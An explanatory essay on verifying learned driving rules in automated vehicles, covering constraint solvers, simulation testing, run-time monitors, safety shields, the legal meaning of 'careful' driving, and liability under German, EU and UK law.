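Learned rules can each look sensible but conflict when combined. Consider a car behind a cyclist on a town street with a solid centre line. German law requires at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town. An algorithm has also learned from local drivers that a car should not follow a slow vehicle for more than a minute. The car now has three rules:

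1. Do not cross a solid line.
2. Leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist.
3. Pass a slow vehicle within 60 seconds.

The lane is 3.25 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide. The cyclist rides half a metre from the kerb and takes up 0.6 metres. Passing with the legal gap of 1.5 metres takes 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.5 + 1.9 = 4.5 metres, so the car would have to cross the line. After a minute, the car must break one of the rules.

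A program called a constraint solver can find such conflicts without simulating any driving. Engineers give it the rules and the possible measurements, and it searches for a situation in which no action satisfies every rule. Here any two of the rules are compatible, so testing them in pairs would miss the conflict, but the solver can show that all three are needed to produce it. Because the learned rule has no legal force, engineers can then drop it or rank it below the other two.

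Engineers find gaps by using the solver to search for situations in which the rules allow two actions with very different consequences. GenEth's principle would fail this check because in some cases it permits steering into a pedestrian. If the solver finishes without finding a conflict or gap, none exists within the situations it was given. But it can't find conflicts or gaps that depend on something the engineers left out, such as a child on the back of the bicycle.

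### Searching simulations for a violation

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can test whether the car follows them by simulating traffic and measuring each formula's robustness, which is the margin by which the car satisfies or violates the rule. For the following-distance rule, robustness is the smallest value during a drive of the gap minus the safe distance.

A search program looks for scenarios that push that margin below zero. It might begin with 100 scenarios that vary the rain, the speed of the car in front and how suddenly another driver cuts in. If the smallest margin among them is four metres, the program makes small changes to the scenario that produced it and runs the test again. The next rounds might reduce the margin to 1.5 metres and then to −0.8 metres, which is a violation that engineers can replay and investigate.

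One violation proves that the simulated car can break the formula, but finding none doesn't prove that it always complies. If 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from realistic traffic contain no violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the car breaks the rule in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. A fleet that meets a million such scenarios a day could still break it almost 1,000 times a day. This calculation requires random scenarios, so a guided search, which picks scenarios for their difficulty, gives no comparable confidence figure when it finds no violation. Guided search is better at finding faults, though, and difficult scenarios are still worth running because the two driving programs in the ScenicRules study differed far more in near-accidents than in ordinary traffic.

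Simulation results also depend on the simulated world behaving like the real one, so regulators require physical tests too. For self-parking cars, the European Commission's amendment lists scenarios in which the car must give way as it leaves a space, yield at junctions and stop for small objects behind curves and on ramps. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can ask for more scenarios. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the car must detect. If the manufacturer set this size too large, a car that would miss a crawling toddler could pass the test, unless the authority objected.

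The British consultation paper cites research by the self-driving company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles on US roads up to January 2025. Its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers overall.

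These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than ordinary drivers do, but weaker evidence that the cars meet Britain's standard, because ordinary drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Crash rates also don't show whether a car obeys traffic law, since a car could crash very rarely and still regularly block cycle lanes.

The British government decided against a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. If human drivers caused one serious crash per ten million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that they did better. After a single crash, they would have to drive even further. The government instead wants to test for careful behaviour before authorisation and expects fewer crashes as a result. This is reasonable while data are scarce,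 but a car that passes every test can still fail in situations the tests didn't cover.

### Monitoring and shielding the car

A run-time monitor checks a formula while the car drives. For a stop sign, it only needs to store whether the car has stopped at the line. The result is undecided until the car stops or enters the junction. If the car enters without having stopped, the monitor reports a violation.

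A monitor can never establish that a car has broken a rule such as "After overtaking, return to the right-hand lane" unless the rule has a deadline, because the car might still return later. Engineers have to add a time limit that the law may not contain. The monitor also relies on the car's sensors, so it will miss a stop-sign violation if the camera misses the sign.

European law requires a recorder, but the minimum data it must log are better suited to explaining crashes than to measuring everyday compliance. The recorder must log an intentional lane-line crossing only if it happens within 30 seconds before an event such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an abandoned lane change. A car that had learned to cross solid lines safely might do so routinely without logging any crossings, and regulators would need broader monitoring data to detect this.

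A shield prevents violations instead of reporting them. For example, a car is approaching a red light on a road divided into four-metre cells. It can travel at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per second (3 is about 43 km/h). Each second, it either keeps its speed or changes it by one cell per second, then moves at the resulting speed. It must not cross the stop line.

Engineers work backwards from the line. A car that moves at speed $u$ this second and then brakes as hard as it can will travel $u + (u-1) + \dots + 1$ cells before stopping. The shield therefore allows speed $u$ only if the distance to the line, $d$, satisfies

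$$d \ge \frac{u(u+1)}{2}.$$

Speeds of 1, 2 and 3 need 1, 3 and 6 cells. If the learned policy asks for more than the shield allows, the car takes the highest permitted speed:

| Second | Cells to the line | Current speed | Speed the policy wants | Highest speed allowed | Speed the car takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

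The car stops exactly at the line. A simpler filter that checked only whether the next move would cross the line would have let the car speed up in the first second, leaving it two cells away at speed 3. Even with full braking, the car would have reached the line at speed 2 and crossed it a second later.

Engineers can prove that this shield always works in the model. An allowed move at speed $u$ leaves at least $u(u-1)/2$ cells, the minimum needed to allow speed $u-1$ in the next second. The car can therefore always brake in time, whatever the policy has learned. This guarantee is much stronger than testing can offer because it covers every sequence of choices the policy could make.

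The proof assumes that the brakes work as modelled and that the light is already red when the shield starts. On ice, the car might fail to slow down in the third second and slide one cell over the line. Engineers can assume weaker brakes, but the car will then also slow down earlier on dry roads, unless it can detect that they are dry. Real traffic also requires much larger calculations. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give $10^{20}$ combinations, so engineers usually have to simplify the model or shield only a few essential rules.

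A shield also enforces whatever rule it receives. If engineers built one from a 61 km/h speed cap learned from speeding drivers, it would let the car exceed a 50 km/h limit.

### When the law says "careful"

Terms such as "careful" and "unreasonable risk" are harder to put in a formula than a rule about red lights. The British government asked the public and the industry what careful and competent driving means, and no clear definition emerged. Most people described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. In public workshops, participants often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

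Authorities are trying different substitutes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers who qualify to train as driving examiners, while British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for learner drivers. For the UN regulation, Britain proposed letting each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, whether with a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). That flexibility would help new methods, but two cars could meet different standards under the same wording.

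One solution is to formalise only the clear cases. Engineers might write one formula for passing a roadside pedestrian too closely, such as with a gap under half a metre, and another for passing carefully, such as with a gap over two metres at low speed. A shield can prevent the first kind of pass, and a monitor can send anything between the two to a person. The method is more useful when clear cases are common, because people have to review the rest. If a fleet passes 10,000 pedestrians a day and 2% of the passes fall between the formulas, reviewers have 200 clips to watch. At 30%, they have 3,000, and most will probably go unwatched.

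Another approach is to learn the meaning of "careful" from decided cases, as researchers have done with Italian criminal judgments. Britain has many such cases because careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. But most cases follow a crash or a police stop, so they contain little about the ordinary close passes that a car must judge all day. An acquittal may mean only that prosecutors couldn't prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, so an algorithm that treated every acquittal as careful driving would learn too low a standard. The German commission's warning about hindsight also applies. Decided cases are safer as a test of a rule than as its only source, because a rule that permits what courts have repeatedly punished is clearly wrong.

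The remaining option is to leave unclear cases to people, as German law does for the common problem of a car that can't continue without breaking traffic law. If a parked van blocks the lane beside a solid line, for example, section 1e requires the car to put itself in a safe state. The car then suggests a manoeuvre, and the technical supervisor decides whether to approve it. This lets the car keep a simple rule against crossing solid lines while a person handles the exceptions. Human review can't help when a child runs into the road, because the car must choose what to do in half a second.

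For such emergencies, people have to review the rule beforehand and its results afterwards. The UN's safety case is one form of advance review, since the authority judges the manufacturer's whole argument rather than a single number. This can cover risks that no formula describes, but two reviewers may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The German commission suggested that an independent public agency study accidents involving automated vehicles and that a neutral body keep a shared catalogue of scenarios. If reviewers added their decisions to such a catalogue, manufacturers could turn the clear ones into formulas, and fewer cases would need human review over time.

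### Who answers for an unlawful rule

A learned rule may have many contributors, including the drivers in the recordings, the people who compared videos, the engineers who chose the features and the company that sold the car. The German commission concluded that as cars take over driving, accountability shifts from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. It also said manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving cars after delivery.

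The first person to pay a victim may still have had no influence over the rule. Under Section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (2003), a vehicle's holder is generally liable even without being at fault. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a 2017 reform doubled the maximum liability to €10 million for personal injury involving highly or fully automated driving. Holder liability helps victims because they don't have to prove what the algorithm learned. But the holder can't correct the rule, so the manufacturer needs its own reason to do so.

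The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. They must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that its car learned a dangerous rule after the sale.

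Britain's draft principles give responsibility for compliance to the regulated body that must keep the vehicle up to the self-driving standard. The EU's parking rules make the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting them, even if another company operates the system. These arrangements suit learned rules because no one has to divide the blame among thousands of annotators. The responsible company chose to use the rule and can test and change it. Evidence that most people preferred the rule would not make it lawful, though it would explain why the company adopted it.

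Regulators still need to know which rule was in use. EU law requires each entry in the car's recorder to identify the software version running at the time. An investigator can use that entry to find every other car with the same version. To explain why that version drove as it did, the investigator would also need the manufacturer's records of the data the software had learned from and the features engineers had removed.
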